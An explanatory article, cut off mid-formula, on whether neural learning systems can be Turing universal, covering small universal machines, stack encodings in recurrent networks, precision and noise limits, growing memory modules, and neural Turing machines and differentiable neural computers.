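# Turing universality in neural learning systems, and the simplest architecture that achieves it

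## What would it mean for a learning neural system to be Turing universal?

A system is Turing universal if, given enough memory and time, it can carry out any computation that a computer can. The term is named after the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1936 modelled a person calculating with pencil and paper as an imaginary device, now called the Turing machine, that was simple enough to prove theorems about. Every general-purpose computer is universal in this sense, except that its memory is finite.

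Artificial neural networks, the systems behind most current artificial intelligence, are trained rather than programmed. A network consists of many simple units joined by adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes those numbers until the network does well on examples. It is not obvious whether a trained network can do everything a programmed computer can, where it would keep its intermediate results, or how small it could be. Work on these questions goes back to the first mathematical model of a network of neurons, in 1943.

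### The Turing machine

A Turing machine has a tape and a finite controller. The tape is an unlimited row of cells, each holding one symbol from a fixed alphabet that includes a blank. The controller is always in one of a fixed number of states and has a head over one cell. At each step, the head reads the symbol in its cell. A table of rules then uses the current state and that symbol to determine what to write in the cell, whether to move one cell left or right, and which state to enter next. Some entries stop the machine.

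Here is a complete machine that adds one to a binary number. It has a single working state, and the head starts over the last digit.

- On 1, write 0 and move left.
- On 0, write 1 and halt.
- On a blank, write 1 and halt.

The rule for 1 is the "carry" of school arithmetic. On the input 1011, which is eleven, the machine runs as follows.

| Tape before the step | Cell under the head | Symbol there | Action |
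|---|---|---|---|
| 1011 | fourth | 1 | write 0, move left |
| 1010 | third | 1 | write 0, move left |
| 1000 | second | 0 | write 1, halt |

The tape now holds 1100, which is twelve. On the input 111, the machine changes all three digits to 0, reaches the blank cell beyond them and writes a 1 there, which gives 1000. The result takes up one more cell than the input. The same three rules work for a number of any length, whereas a list of answers would need sixteen entries for four-digit numbers and would double in length with each further digit.

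Incrementing makes only modest use of the tape, because the machine never returns to a cell it has changed. Checking whether parentheses balance requires going back. The head moves right to the first closing parenthesis, crosses it out, moves left to the nearest opening one, crosses that out too, and starts again. Later steps depend on these marks. The engineer Victor Eliashberg uses a twelve-rule checker of this kind in *What Is Working Memory and Mental Imagery?* (2002).

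### Universal machines

The increment machine does one job, and a different job needs a different table. Turing showed that a single table can do the work of all the others. A machine with such a table is called universal. Its tape holds the rules of some machine M, written as a string of symbols, followed by M's input. The universal machine reads these rules and does to the input whatever M would have done. It works as an interpreter, repeatedly looking up which of M's rules applies and making the change that rule prescribes. In the example from *Universal Turing Machine (Minsky's version)*, one trip around the main loop carries out one rule of the simulated machine.

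In 1956 Claude Shannon asked how small a universal Turing machine can be, measured by its numbers of states and symbols. Researchers then competed to find smaller machines, and Marvin Minsky reached 7 states and 4 symbols in 1962 (Neary and Woods, 2011, *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*). The smallest known machine with 2 symbols has 15 states, and hence a table of just 30 entries (Neary and Woods, 2009, *Four Small Universal Turing Machines*). No machine with 2 symbols and only 2 or 3 states can be universal, because a procedure exists that decides whether machines that small will ever halt, and Turing proved that no such procedure can exist for a universal machine. A wide gap remains between the known machines and the proven limits.

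Researchers are still looking for smaller universal Turing machines, and restricting the rules makes them harder to find. *On Small Universal Reversible Turing Machines* (2026) adds nine universal machines whose every step can be undone. The smallest known machine of this kind with three states needs 600 symbols, and nobody knows whether reversibility requires that many.

Small universal machines are useful mainly in proofs. To prove that a new system is universal, it is enough to show that it can imitate a machine already known to be universal, and there is less to imitate when that machine has few rules. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) translated the 15-state machine into 2,027 rewriting rules, then checked that a Google language model applied each rule correctly under a single prompt. This check would have taken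 far more work with a much larger machine.

The 15-state machine has also been used in pure mathematics. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, studied finite automata that move between states at random. Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda had proved in 1969 that no procedure can decide whether such an automaton accepts at least one input with more than a given probability. Rote showed that this remains true even for one fixed automaton, when only the probabilities of its starting states vary. The proof turns the rules of a universal machine into matrices, so Rote compared the machines in the literature and found that the 15-state machine gave the fewest. A rule that moves left needs two matrices, and a rule that moves right or halts needs one. Rote therefore flipped the tape, which gave 14 left-moving rules and 16 others. These need 28 + 16 = 44 matrices, and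 9 auxiliary matrices bring the total to 53.

A short table, however, moves the complexity into the encoded program on the tape and into the running time. If the original machine takes t steps, the 15-state machine may take on the order of t^6. Ignoring constant factors, a computation of a thousand steps would then become one of 10^18, which would take over thirty years at a billion steps a second. The record also depends on the counting conventions. If the tape may start with an endlessly repeated pattern in place of blanks, 2 states and 4 symbols are enough, as Neary and Woods report in their survey. The pattern replaces some of the rules the machine would otherwise need.

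### Neurons, weights and the limits of a finite network

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram describes an artificial neuron that multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. In the oldest version, that function is a threshold, so the neuron outputs 1 if the sum is large enough and 0 otherwise. In a recurrent network, some outputs return as inputs at the next step, so the network's current behavior can depend on earlier inputs.

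The usual way to train a network is gradient descent. For each weight, the procedure calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error on the training examples. It then shifts all the weights a little in the directions that lower the error, and repeats both steps many times.

Now take a recurrent network whose training is over. Suppose that it has n neurons and that each can take k different values. The network as a whole then has k^n possible configurations, and the next one depends only on the present one and on the incoming symbol:

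s(t+1) = F(s(t), x(t))

A neural network with a fixed number of neurons, each storing a fixed number of bits, is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states and no other memory. A hundred on/off neurons give 2^100 states, about 10^30. A thousand neurons that each store a 32-bit number give 2^32,000. Both numbers are enormous but finite, and they don't grow with the length of the input.

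*Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (Merrill, 2021) recounts how the theory of finite automata grew out of the study of neural circuits. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed their networks of on/off neurons in 1943, and Stephen Kleene worked out in the 1950s which patterns such networks can recognise. The networks are equivalent to finite automata, so for any finite automaton there is a recurrent network of on/off neurons that behaves in the same way.

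One of Merrill's examples, the set of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, shows a limit of finite automata. Suppose a network with K configurations could recognise exactly these strings. If it is given runs of a's of K + 1 different lengths, two of them, of lengths i and j, must leave it in the same configuration, because there are more runs than configurations. The network then cannot tell which of the two runs it saw, so if i b's follow, it must give the same verdict in both cases. That verdict is wrong in one of them, because only the string with i a's has equal numbers of a's and b's. Better training would not help, since the argument holds for any weights.

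A Turing machine is a finite automaton with a tape attached. A network of finitely many neurons, each with finitely many states, can therefore act as the controller, and a very small network would be enough for the 15-state machine. The network has no tape, so whether the whole system is universal depends on its memory.

Some kinds of unlimited memory are not enough for Turing universality. An automaton with a single stack can read only the top item and must discard it to reach the one beneath. It can match a's with b's, but it cannot check for equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, because matching the b's uses up its record of the a's. A single queue gives an automaton the full power of a Turing machine, as Schuurmans and colleagues note. The automaton can move each symbol from the front of the queue to the back, and so go through everything it has stored without losing any of it.

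Every proof that some kind of neural network is universal has to make an assumption that avoids the counting argument. Some proofs allow a neuron to hold a number with unlimited digits. Others connect the network to an external memory or let it read back an ever longer string of its own output. These assumptions describe quite different machines, and much of the disagreement in the literature is about which assumptions are acceptable.

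### Complete, universal, learnable

The claim that neural networks "are Turing-complete" can mean several things. In the strict sense, Turing completeness is a property of a class of systems. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) defines a class as Turing-complete if, for every function that some Turing machine can compute, the class contains a member that computes it. The member may differ from function to function, so one set of network weights might do addition and another might sort lists, with no single network able to do both.

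Universality is a property of one fixed system, which must be able to run any program given to it as input. A class of systems that is complete in the strict sense must contain a universal member, because running a given program on a given input is itself a computable task. This holds only if each member accepts inputs of every length. Cui and colleagues argue that many proofs about transformers, the networks behind today's language models, in effect use a larger or more precise network for longer inputs, and so establish less than their titles suggest.

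Both notions are separate from learnability, which is the claim that a training procedure can find the right weights from a feasible amount of data and computation. To prove that a class is complete, a mathematician may choose the weights by hand, to any number of digits, without explaining how training would arrive at them. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in 1992 that recurrent networks are Turing-complete if their neurons can store fractions of unlimited precision. Yet in the experiments that Merrill reviews, plain recurrent networks could not reliably learn to recognise equal runs of a's and b's. Merrill suspects that gradient descent cannot find the hand-built solutions because a tiny change in the weights ruins them.

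"Learning" can mean two things. Training might produce a universal system once, after which programs arrive as ordinary input, or the system might learn each program separately from a teacher who demonstrates it. Eliashberg means the second. In the 2002 paper, a system is universal for a class of machines if, for every machine in the class, some content of the system's memory makes it behave like that machine. It is a learning system if the procedure that fills the memory "satisfies our intuitive notion of learning", a notion Eliashberg deliberately leaves undefined. This standard is generous, since a system that only records every rule the teacher shows it would pass. Most machine-learning researchers would also want the system to handle cases that no teacher had shown.

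### What "in principle" allows

Strictly speaking, no physical object is universal. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory holds about 137 billion bits, so its memory has at most 2 to the power of 137 billion configurations, and the argument about a's and b's applies to it too. People still reasonably call it universal because the logic of its programs doesn't depend on the size of its memory. With more storage, the same program could handle longer inputs, just as the increment machine could with more tape.

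That suggests we can test any claim of universality "in principle" by asking what has to change when a problem outgrows the memory. If the system needs only more blank storage and more time, the claim is as good as the same claim about a laptop. If the controller has to be made bigger, retrained, or given numbers with more digits, the claim is about a series of systems, none of which is universal by itself.

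Turing universality also assumes that the machine makes no mistakes, which is a stronger assumption for a trained network than for a table of rules. A controller with an independent one-in-a-million chance of picking the wrong rule at each step has only about a 37 per cent chance of completing a million steps without an error.

### Eliashberg's question

The question "What is the simplest architecture of a Turing universal learning system?" comes from Eliashberg (2009), in *A nonclassical symbolic theory of working memory, mental computations, and mental set*. Eliashberg observes that skilled abacus users learn to calculate on an imagined abacus as efficiently as on a real one, and that strong chess players can play on an imagined board. He reasons that a person with a good visual memory could be taught to perform any computation on an imagined memory aid, leaving aside "theoretically unimportant"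 limits on its size. The brain would then be a Turing universal learning system.

The imagined abacus may not show that the brain is Turing universal. It has a fixed number of rods, so on its own it shows only that people can emulate a small read/write memory. Emulating a larger one might take more practice or more brain, in which case the size limit may matter. The question of universality still makes sense for any system that learns, whether or not the brain is universal.

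Eliashberg links Turing universality to the question of how a system can learn to simulate a read/write memory. According to the 2009 paper, a system that cannot do this cannot be a Turing universal learning system. That is right if the system has to compute without outside help. If it has a real tape, it needs to learn only the controller. Eliashberg starts with this easier case in the 2002 paper, then removes the tape.

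Eliashberg does not define "simplest" in the 2009 paper, but the closing remarks on method give a hint. They argue that the untrained brain must have a fairly short description, in the range of megabytes, because the genome must encode it and holds only about 700 megabytes. The description of a trained brain would take terabytes. On this view, it is the untrained system that should be simple.

Others would count neurons, the digits that each neuron stores, or the controller's rules. Lowering one count can raise another. Shannon found that, within limits, a Turing machine can use fewer states if it has more symbols, and vice versa. Similarly, a neural network can use fewer neurons if each one stores a longer number. An external memory can reduce both the number of neurons and the digits each one stores, but only if the memory itself is left out of the count.

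## Can finitely many neurons hold an unbounded memory?

The counting argument against finite networks assumes that each neuron can take only k values. If a neuron's output can be any fraction between 0 and 1, a single neuron can hold a string of any length in the digits of one number. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, used this encoding to prove that a fixed recurrent network can be universal. The difficulty was reading and changing the digits with neurons that only add up weighted inputs and pass the sum through a fixed function.

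They chose the saturated-linear function σ:

σ(x) = 0 if x < 0, x if 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, and 1 if x > 1

This function changes numbers below 0 to 0 and numbers above 1 to 1, and leaves the rest unchanged. A threshold would not work because it turns every sum into 0 or 1, which loses the digits.

### A stack in one number

The construction splits the tape at the head and stores the two parts as stacks, each with its top nearest the head. One stack is too weak for universality, but two are enough. To move the head one cell, the machine transfers a symbol from one stack to the other, so it can reach any part of the tape.

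Each stack must then be encoded as a number. According to *On the Representational Capacity of Recurrent Neural Language Models* (2023), a suitable encoding must make the top symbol easy to read and the number easy to update. Treating the symbols as binary digits after the point makes the top symbol hard to read, because stacks with different top symbols can have nearly equal values. For example, the binary fractions 0.1000 and 0.0111 differ by only 1/16, and longer strings give even closer pairs. A continuous function with fixed weights therefore cannot output 1 for one member of every such pair and 0 for the other. This encoding also gives an empty stack the same value as a stack of zeros.

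Siegelmann and Sontag therefore used base 4, writing a stored 0 as the digit 1 and a stored 1 as the digit 3. A stack that holds the bits b₁, b₂, …, bₖ from the top down becomes

q = Σ (2bᵢ + 1) / 4ⁱ, for i from 1 to k

and an empty stack becomes 0. The stack 1, 0 is 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. Any stack with a 0 on top has a value of at least 1/4 and below 1/2, and any stack with a 1 on top has a value of at least 3/4. No stack falls between 1/2 and 3/4, and this gap lets a single neuron read the top symbol exactly. Similar gaps recur at every scale, as in the fractal known as the Cantor set, so they are still there after the digits shift.

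| Operation | Formula | Result for the stack 1, 0 (q = 13/16) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top | σ(4q − 2) | σ(5/4) = 1 |
| Test whether anything is there | σ(4q) | σ(13/4) = 1 |
| Push 0 | q/4 + 1/4 | 29/64 |
| Push 1 | q/4 + 3/4 | 61/64 |
| Pop | 4q − 2 × top − 1 | 1/4 |

Dividing by 4 moves every digit one place to the right, which makes room for a new one. Multiplying by 4 moves the digits back, and the subtraction removes the one that is now to the left of the point. The 1/4 that remains after the pop encodes a stack that holds a single 0. Another pop gives 4 × 1/4 − 0 − 1 = 0, which encodes the empty stack.

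### One step of the increment machine

The increment machine from the previous section starts on 1011 with its head over the last digit. Let the left stack include the symbol under the head. From the top down, it then holds 1, 1, 0, 1:

3/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 + 3/256 = 247/256

The right stack is empty, so its value is 0. Reading the top of the left stack gives σ(4 × 247/256 − 2) = 1, and the machine's rule for 1 is to write 0 and move left. In terms of stacks, the network pops the 1 from the left and pushes a 0 onto the right:

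- left: 4 × 247/256 − 2 − 1 = 55/64, which is the stack 1, 0, 1
- right: 0/4 + 1/4 = 1/4, which is the stack 0

Together, the two stacks represent the tape 1010 with the head over the third digit, as they should. The next step changes their values to 7/16 and 5/16 and leaves the head over a 0. Overwriting that 0 with a 1, by a pop and a push on the same stack, gives 15/16 and 5/16, which represent 1100. If the head had run off the left end of the number, the network would have detected an empty stack and applied the rule for a blank.

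*A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) implements the same construction. Its example checks whether parentheses balance, keeping the unread input on one stack and the unmatched opening parentheses on the other.

### Choosing an operation without multiplying

The formulas above show how to pop or push, but the network must also do so only when the rules call for it. The natural method is to multiply each possible result by a control signal that is 1 or 0, but ordinary neurons only add. Jordan Pollack, who had designed a universal network with multiplying neurons in 1987, conjectured that universality required them. Siegelmann (1993), in *Foundations of Recurrent Neural Networks*, recalls that many in the field believed this for a time.

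Siegelmann and Sontag refuted the conjecture with a simple trick. Let v be a possible new value for the stack, between 0 and 1, and let c be the control signal. Then

σ(v + c − 1)

equals v when c is 1, and 0 when c is 0, because v − 1 is never positive. The network calculates four candidates for each stack (no change, push 0, push 1 and pop), suppresses three of them in this way and adds up the results. In the increment step, only the pop survives on the left stack, so the sum is 55/64.

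The control signals come from neurons that detect combinations of the controller's state and the stack readings. They use the same arithmetic, since σ(a + b − 1) is 1 only if a and b are both 1.

### A universal network and its running time

Siegelmann and Sontag built a universal network by applying the construction to a universal machine. They converted Minsky's machine, which has 7 states and 4 symbols, into a two-stack machine with 84 states. Their earlier network, in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (1991), needed almost 100,000 neurons, while the 1992 version has 1,058. Siegelmann's dissertation reduced this to 886, the figure also given in the 1995 journal version, and later constructions use far fewer.

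Of these 886 neurons, 842 represent the controller's states or detect combinations of states and readings. Another 28 handle the stacks, and 16 handle input and output. Beim Graben and Potthast (2013) observe in *Universal neural field computation* that the tape essentially occupies two units. The count therefore depends mostly on how efficiently the network implements a finite automaton. Siegelmann calls the estimate very conservative.

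The program and its data arrive one bit at a time on an input line, while a second line signals when the input has ended. A few neurons push the incoming bits onto a stack, and then the rest of the network starts computing. Because the program is part of the input, this single network is universal, not just a member of a Turing-complete class. Siegelmann notes that one version of the proof needs only weights that are fractions with denominators up to 4 and numerators between −4 and 8. The unlimited precision is therefore all in the neurons' outputs, which change as the network runs.

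The 1992 network makes four updates for each step of the simulated machine. If that machine takes T steps on an input of length n, the network takes 4T updates plus a number proportional to n. The 886-neuron network has two layers and needs two updates per step. Siegelmann merged the layers to get one update per step, but that version may be much larger. Its formula allows up to 625 detectors for each of the 84 states, though not all are necessary.

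Here T is the running time of the simulated machine, which can be much longer than the input, so the theorem requires a network that can keep running after the input ends. Merrill contrasts this with the usual way of running recurrent networks, in which the network makes one update per input symbol and must then answer.

Universality also makes these networks hard to predict. Siegelmann and Sontag point out that no procedure can determine, for every such network, whether a given neuron will ever output 0 or whether the network will ever settle into an unchanging state, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem. For networks of threshold neurons, a procedure exists because there are only finitely many states to check.

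### Real-valued weights

If the weights may be arbitrary real numbers, the networks become more powerful than Turing machines. *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1994) proved that a single irrational weight is enough. Its digits can describe a logic circuit for every input length, and a network of roughly 1,000 neurons can read off the circuit it needs and run it. These circuits don't have to be ones a program could generate, so the network can answer questions that no Turing machine can. Given exponential time, such networks can decide membership in any set of binary strings. But the answers must be in the weight from the start, so someone would have to set a physical quantity correctly to infinitely many digits that no procedure can compute. The paper also showed that a run of T steps depends only on a number of digits proportional to T. Over any finite period,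 a network with rational weights would therefore behave in the same way, so no experiment could show that a device had the extra power.

### What the digits cost

When the weights are rational, a neuron that stores a stack has finitely many digits at each moment, because the stack holds finitely many symbols. Siegelmann and Sontag compare this to a Turing machine's tape, whose used part is always finite. The comparison is fair in theory, but in a physical device, adding digits to a number is quite different from adding cells to a tape.

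Each bit on the stack is stored as a base-4 digit, which takes two bits of precision. The usual 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, enough for about 26 stack symbols. If the network pushes many more, rounding destroys the symbols at the bottom of the stack, which are furthest from the head. The error doesn't show until the head returns to that part of the tape.

A tape of a million symbols, split evenly between the stacks, needs two neurons with a million bits of precision each. Software can store such numbers by spreading their digits over a computer's ordinary memory, but that memory is then the unbounded store, and each "neuron" is a name for a large part of it. Each update must also process a million bits, so counting T updates understates the work.

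One could try to store the number in an analog device as a single physical quantity, such as a voltage between 0 and 1 volt. The twenty-sixth symbol would then change the voltage by less than 10⁻¹⁵ volts, and reading each further symbol would require a measurement four times as precise. A tape, by contrast, grows by adding cells that are no harder to read than the old ones.

Small errors grow too. Each pop multiplies the stack's value by 4, along with any error in it. After nine pops, an error of one part in a million exceeds 1/4, the width of the gap between stack values with a top symbol of 0 and those with a top symbol of 1. Siegelmann and Sontag (1994) describe their networks as weakly robust, in the sense that small enough changes do not affect the computation over a finite time. However, the largest change the network can tolerate shrinks exponentially as the computation gets longer.

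### Noise

Noise disturbs the values in a real analog device at every step. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, proved that arbitrarily small noise reduces such a network to the power of a finite automaton. Their result covers most realistic kinds of noise, including Gaussian noise, and requires only that the network answer correctly with a probability that exceeds one half by some fixed margin. The limit holds even with unlimited running time and real-valued weights.

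A noisy network whose states lie in a bounded space has only finitely many usable memories, by roughly the same counting argument as before. Noise turns each exact state into a cloud of possible states. If the clouds around two states overlap almost entirely, no later processing can reliably tell which one the network was in, and only finitely many clearly different clouds fit into a bounded space.

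A bounded space can contain infinitely many separate regions. M. Casey's 1996 proof of a special case assumed that it could not. Maass and Orponen refuted this assumption with the intervals from 1/3 to 1/2, 1/5 to 1/4, 1/7 to 1/6 and so on, which all fit between 0 and 1 without touching. The stack encoding relies on ever narrower intervals like these, so it fails under noise, which makes intervals below a certain width useless.

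Maass and Orponen also found that, for any finite automaton, there is a recurrent network that imitates it perfectly despite noise, provided that no disturbance exceeds some small fixed size. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, and Maass and Sontag showed that a network with Gaussian noise cannot even recognise the strings that begin with 0. To do so, it would have to remember one bit for as long as the input lasted, and on a long enough input the noise erases that bit.

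I would have to give up either the fixed number of neurons or the bounded range of their values to escape this theorem.

### Networks with fixed precision

Digital hardware avoids the noise by rounding, which limits it to fixed precision. In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) studied what recurrent networks can do with fixed precision and running time proportional to the length of the input. They compared designs that were then standard for processing text, including the LSTM and the GRU. They found that the LSTM can count, because it has internal values that it can increase or decrease by a fixed amount at each step. The GRU blends old and new values, which keeps its state within fixed bounds and prevents it from counting. They also found that trained LSTMs use counting. To recognise a run of a's followed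 by equally many b's, an LSTM can add 1 for each a, subtract 1 for each b and check that the result is 0.

Counting needs far less precision than storing a stack. With 24 bits, a counter can go past sixteen million, whereas a stack in the base-4 code holds twelve symbols. But a counter with a fixed number of bits eventually overflows. Korsky and Berwick (2019), in *On the Computational Power of RNNs*, showed that the old equivalence between on/off networks and finite automata also holds for simple recurrent networks with fixed precision. Their construction needs one neuron for each pair of a state and an input symbol.

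These results do not contradict Siegelmann and Sontag's theorem, because the theorem makes stronger assumptions. *Nondeterministic Stacks in Neural Networks* (2023) lists the theorem's two assumptions as infinite precision and unlimited extra steps, and notes that neither generally holds in practice. The precision only has to be unbounded, not infinite, but that doesn't generally hold in practice either.

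### Memory modules that grow

In *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks*, Chung and Siegelmann (2021) kept the precision fixed and let the number of neurons grow. Each neuron holds at most p tape symbols, where p can be as small as 2. The network stores only the symbols nearest the head. The rest of the tape is stored in two "growing memory modules", one for each side of the head, which are stacks of neurons.

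Their example uses four tape symbols, coded as 1, 3, 5 and 7, with p = 3. Suppose the left side of the tape, reading outwards from the head, is 3 5 7 3 5 5 3 7. A tape neuron inside the network holds the nearest two symbols in base 8, as 3/8 + 5/64 = 29/64. The module holds the other six in two neurons, with 7 3 5 on top and 5 3 7 below. A "guard" neuron records that the tape neuron currently holds two symbols.

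When the head moves, the module comes into play only at the edge of a block:

1. The head moves left, and one symbol passes to the right side of the tape. The tape neuron now holds one symbol, and the guard neuron changes to match.
2. The head moves left again, which empties the tape neuron. The network copies the block 7 3 5 into it from the top of the module and sets the guard to three. The module discards its top neuron, so that 5 3 7 is now on top.
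3. The head moves right, which adds a symbol to the left side. The tape neuron is already full, so the network sends its block back to the module, which creates a new neuron to hold it. The tape neuron starts again with the one new symbol.

Two neurons in the network, a push neuron and a pop neuron, operate each module. If the push neuron has a positive value after an update, the module adds a neuron with that value to the stack and resets the push neuron to 0. The pop neuron normally shows the value on top of the stack. When the network sets the pop neuron to 0, the module removes the top neuron and sets the pop neuron to the next value, or to a default value if the stack is empty.

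The network takes three updates to simulate one machine step, however long the tape is. It first identifies the combination of state and symbol, then computes the new state and the shifted tape in temporary neurons, and finally copies the result into the tape neurons. Most of the memory does not change during these updates, because the head needs at least kp machine steps to reach the kth neuron from the top of a module.

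Chung and Siegelmann give formulas for the size of the network. For a machine with Q states and G symbols, a network with unbounded precision needs

2G + ⌈log₂ Q⌉ + QG + 5

neurons, where the brackets mean rounding up. With bounded precision and two modules, the final 5 becomes 19. A universal machine with 6 states and 4 symbols gives 8 + 3 + 24 + 5 = 40 neurons in the unbounded case and 54 in the bounded one. So fixed precision costs just 14 extra neurons, but the 54 do not include the neurons in the modules, whose number grows with the tape. Both networks also inherit the slowness of small universal machines.

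### Is growth an external memory under another name?

Chung and Siegelmann call the cells of a module neurons and compare their recruitment with the birth of new neurons in the adult hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. But a stored neuron in their construction receives no weighted inputs and applies no σ. It only keeps its value until the module discards it, so a register in a computer's memory would serve equally well. The rules for adding and removing cells are also separate from the equation that updates the network. The growing module is therefore an external memory by the definition used here, which is a store outside the network's own neurons and weights.

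That doesn't count against its universality. When a problem outgrows the memory, the modules need more cells of the same kind, but the 54 neurons and their weights stay the same. The system therefore passes the same test as a laptop, whereas a stack stored in a single neuron fails it because it needs ever more precise numbers. But the neural part is a finite automaton again, and it was known long before that such an automaton becomes universal with two unbounded stacks. Chung and Siegelmann add an explicit small network that works with a very simple memory and only needs to access the top of it.

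They also consider moving the memory inside the network, so that ordinary weighted connections do the pushing and popping. For a tape limited to F cells, this takes a number of neurons proportional to F/p. Such a network does emulate its memory, but each tape length needs a different network. To handle every length, a network would have to keep adding neurons and connections as it ran, following some rule for where they go. If that rule is fixed and repeats the same pattern, the growth is hardly different from adding blank tape. If each extension needs new weights from a designer or further training, the result is a series of ever larger machines.

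Designers calculated the weights of all the universal networks described here from a machine's table of rules, rather than training the networks. Gradient descent cannot train the growing modules directly, because a module either adds a cell or does not, and a slight change in a weight usually does not affect which happens. Chung and Siegelmann suggest building a smooth version of the module or using a learning method that handles all-or-nothing choices.

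## How do neural Turing machines and other differentiable memories work?

Like a growing memory module, a tape head is hard to train by gradient descent. The head is always over one cell or another, and a slight change in a weight can't move it part of the way between them. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) solved this by putting the head over every cell at once, to different degrees. The machine reads a weighted average of the whole memory, and each write changes every cell a little. A slight change in the controller's weights then slightly changes what the machine reads, so gradient descent can train the controller to use its memory.

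### Reading and writing

The memory is a table of N rows, each holding the same small number of values. The controller is a neural network that receives the current input together with whatever it read at the previous step, and it directs one or more heads. Each head has a weighting w, which gives every row a share between 0 and 1. The shares add up to 1. If M(i) is the content of row i, the head reads

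r = Σ w(i) M(i)

With the whole weighting on one row, the head returns exactly that row, like the head of a Turing machine.

To write, the controller supplies an erase vector e, with values between 0 and 1, and an add vector a. Each row then changes as follows, position by position:

M(i) ← M(i) × (1 − w(i) e) + w(i) a

If w(i) and e are both close to 1, the new content replaces the old. If w(i) is 0, the row is unchanged. Because e has a separate value for each position in the row, the controller can also overwrite only part of it.

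### Choosing a row

The controller outputs a few settings for each head instead of a row number, and four steps turn these settings into a new weighting.

1. **Content match.** The controller produces a key k, and the machine compares it with every row. The measure is cosine similarity K, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. Row i gets the share exp(β K(k, M(i))) / Σ exp(β K(k, M(j))), where the sum runs over all rows j. A larger β concentrates the weighting on the best match.
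2. **Interpolation.** A gate g mixes this result with the head's previous weighting: g × content match + (1 − g) × previous weighting. With g at 0, the head ignores content and starts from where it was.
3. **Shift.** The controller divides a total of 1 between moving back, staying and moving forward, and the weighting moves accordingly. The rows form a ring, so the first row follows the last.
4. **Sharpening.** The machine raises each share to a power γ, which is at least 1, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1 again. Large shares grow at the expense of small ones.

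For example, a memory might have three rows, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), with the head last on row 3. The task requires writing to the row after the one that holds (1, 0). The controller outputs the key (1, 0) with key strength β = 2, interpolation gate g = 0.9, shift weights of 0.1 for staying and 0.9 for moving forward one row, and sharpening exponent γ = 3.

| Weighting | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
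|---|---|---|---|
| Previous step | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After content match | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| After interpolation | 0.780 | 0.106 | 0.114 |
| After shift | 0.181 | 0.713 | 0.106 |
| After sharpening | 0.016 | 0.981 | 0.003 |

In the shift, for example, row 2 receives 0.9 × 0.780 from row 1 and keeps 0.1 × 0.106 from its own share, for a total of 0.713.

The head now writes (0.5, 0.5), with both erase values at 1. Row 2 becomes (0.490, 0.510), which is close to the target, but row 1 also changes, to (0.992, 0.008), and row 3 to (−0.995, 0.002). A head that reads with the same weighting gets (0.494, 0.500). These small errors occur because the memory operations are smooth. That smoothness also means that if the final answer is wrong, the training algorithm can calculate how a slightly different β, g or shift would have changed it.

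### What neural Turing machines learned

Graves and colleagues tested whether the neural Turing machine had learned a procedure or only fit its examples by giving it inputs longer than any in training. In the copying task, the network received a sequence of random eight-bit vectors and an end marker, then had to reproduce the sequence without further input. They trained it on lengths from 1 to 20, with a memory of 128 rows. It copied sequences of 30 and 50 vectors with very few mistakes. At length 120 it output one vector twice, which shifted everything after it one place late. An LSTM with no external memory copied almost perfectly up to length 20, but its performance deteriorated rapidly on longer sequences.

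The weightings showed that the head wrote each vector to a row and then moved forward by one. At the end marker, it jumped back to the first row by content match and moved forward again, reading each row. Graves and colleagues remark that a human programmer would write essentially the same loop. The loop works only up to 128 vectors, because after that the head wraps around to the start of the memory and overwrites the first vectors.

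Another task needed both kinds of addressing. The network saw a list of items, each made of three six-bit vectors, then one of the items again, and had to output the item that came next in the list. After training on lists of two to six items, the version with a feedforward controller, which has no memory of its own, was nearly perfect on lists of twelve. Inspecting the memory of another version, which had an LSTM controller, showed how it solved the task. It stored a compressed summary of each item when the item ended. When the query arrived, it summarized the queried item in the same way, found the matching row and moved forward by one. Neural Turing machines learned the task in about 30,000 training episodes, while an LSTM without external memory had not solved it after a million.

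The machine learned some parts of a procedure better than others. In one task, it had to copy a sequence a given number of times, up to ten in training, and then output an end marker. When the number was higher than in training, it still copied fairly accurately but failed to track the number of copies, outputting the end marker after every copy beyond the eleventh. Graves and colleagues suspect this happened because the machine represented the count as the size of a single number, which does not extend easily beyond the trained range.

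### The differentiable neural computer

A neural Turing machine does not track which memory rows are free, so new data can overwrite data that is still needed. It also loses the order of its writes whenever the head jumps. *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016) introduced the differentiable neural computer to deal with both problems.

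The machine keeps a usage value u between 0 and 1 for every row of its memory. A write raises the usage of the rows it touches, and after a read the controller can open a "free gate" that lowers the usage of the rows just read. To find space for new data, the machine sorts the rows from least to most used. Each row's share of the write is (1 − u) multiplied by the usages of all the less-used rows. With usages of 1, 0.2 and 0.9, row 2 gets 0.8, row 3 gets 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and row 1 gets nothing. These shares add up to 0.82, and the total falls as the memory fills, so a write to a nearly full memory is weak. In one test, a network with ten rows copied ten sequences in succession, 50 vectors in all, by freeing each row as soon as it had read it.

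A second table, L, records the order of writes. The entry L(i, j) is close to 1 if the machine wrote to row i directly after row j. Each write with weighting w updates it:

L(i, j) ← (1 − w(i) − w(j)) L(i, j) + w(i) p(j)

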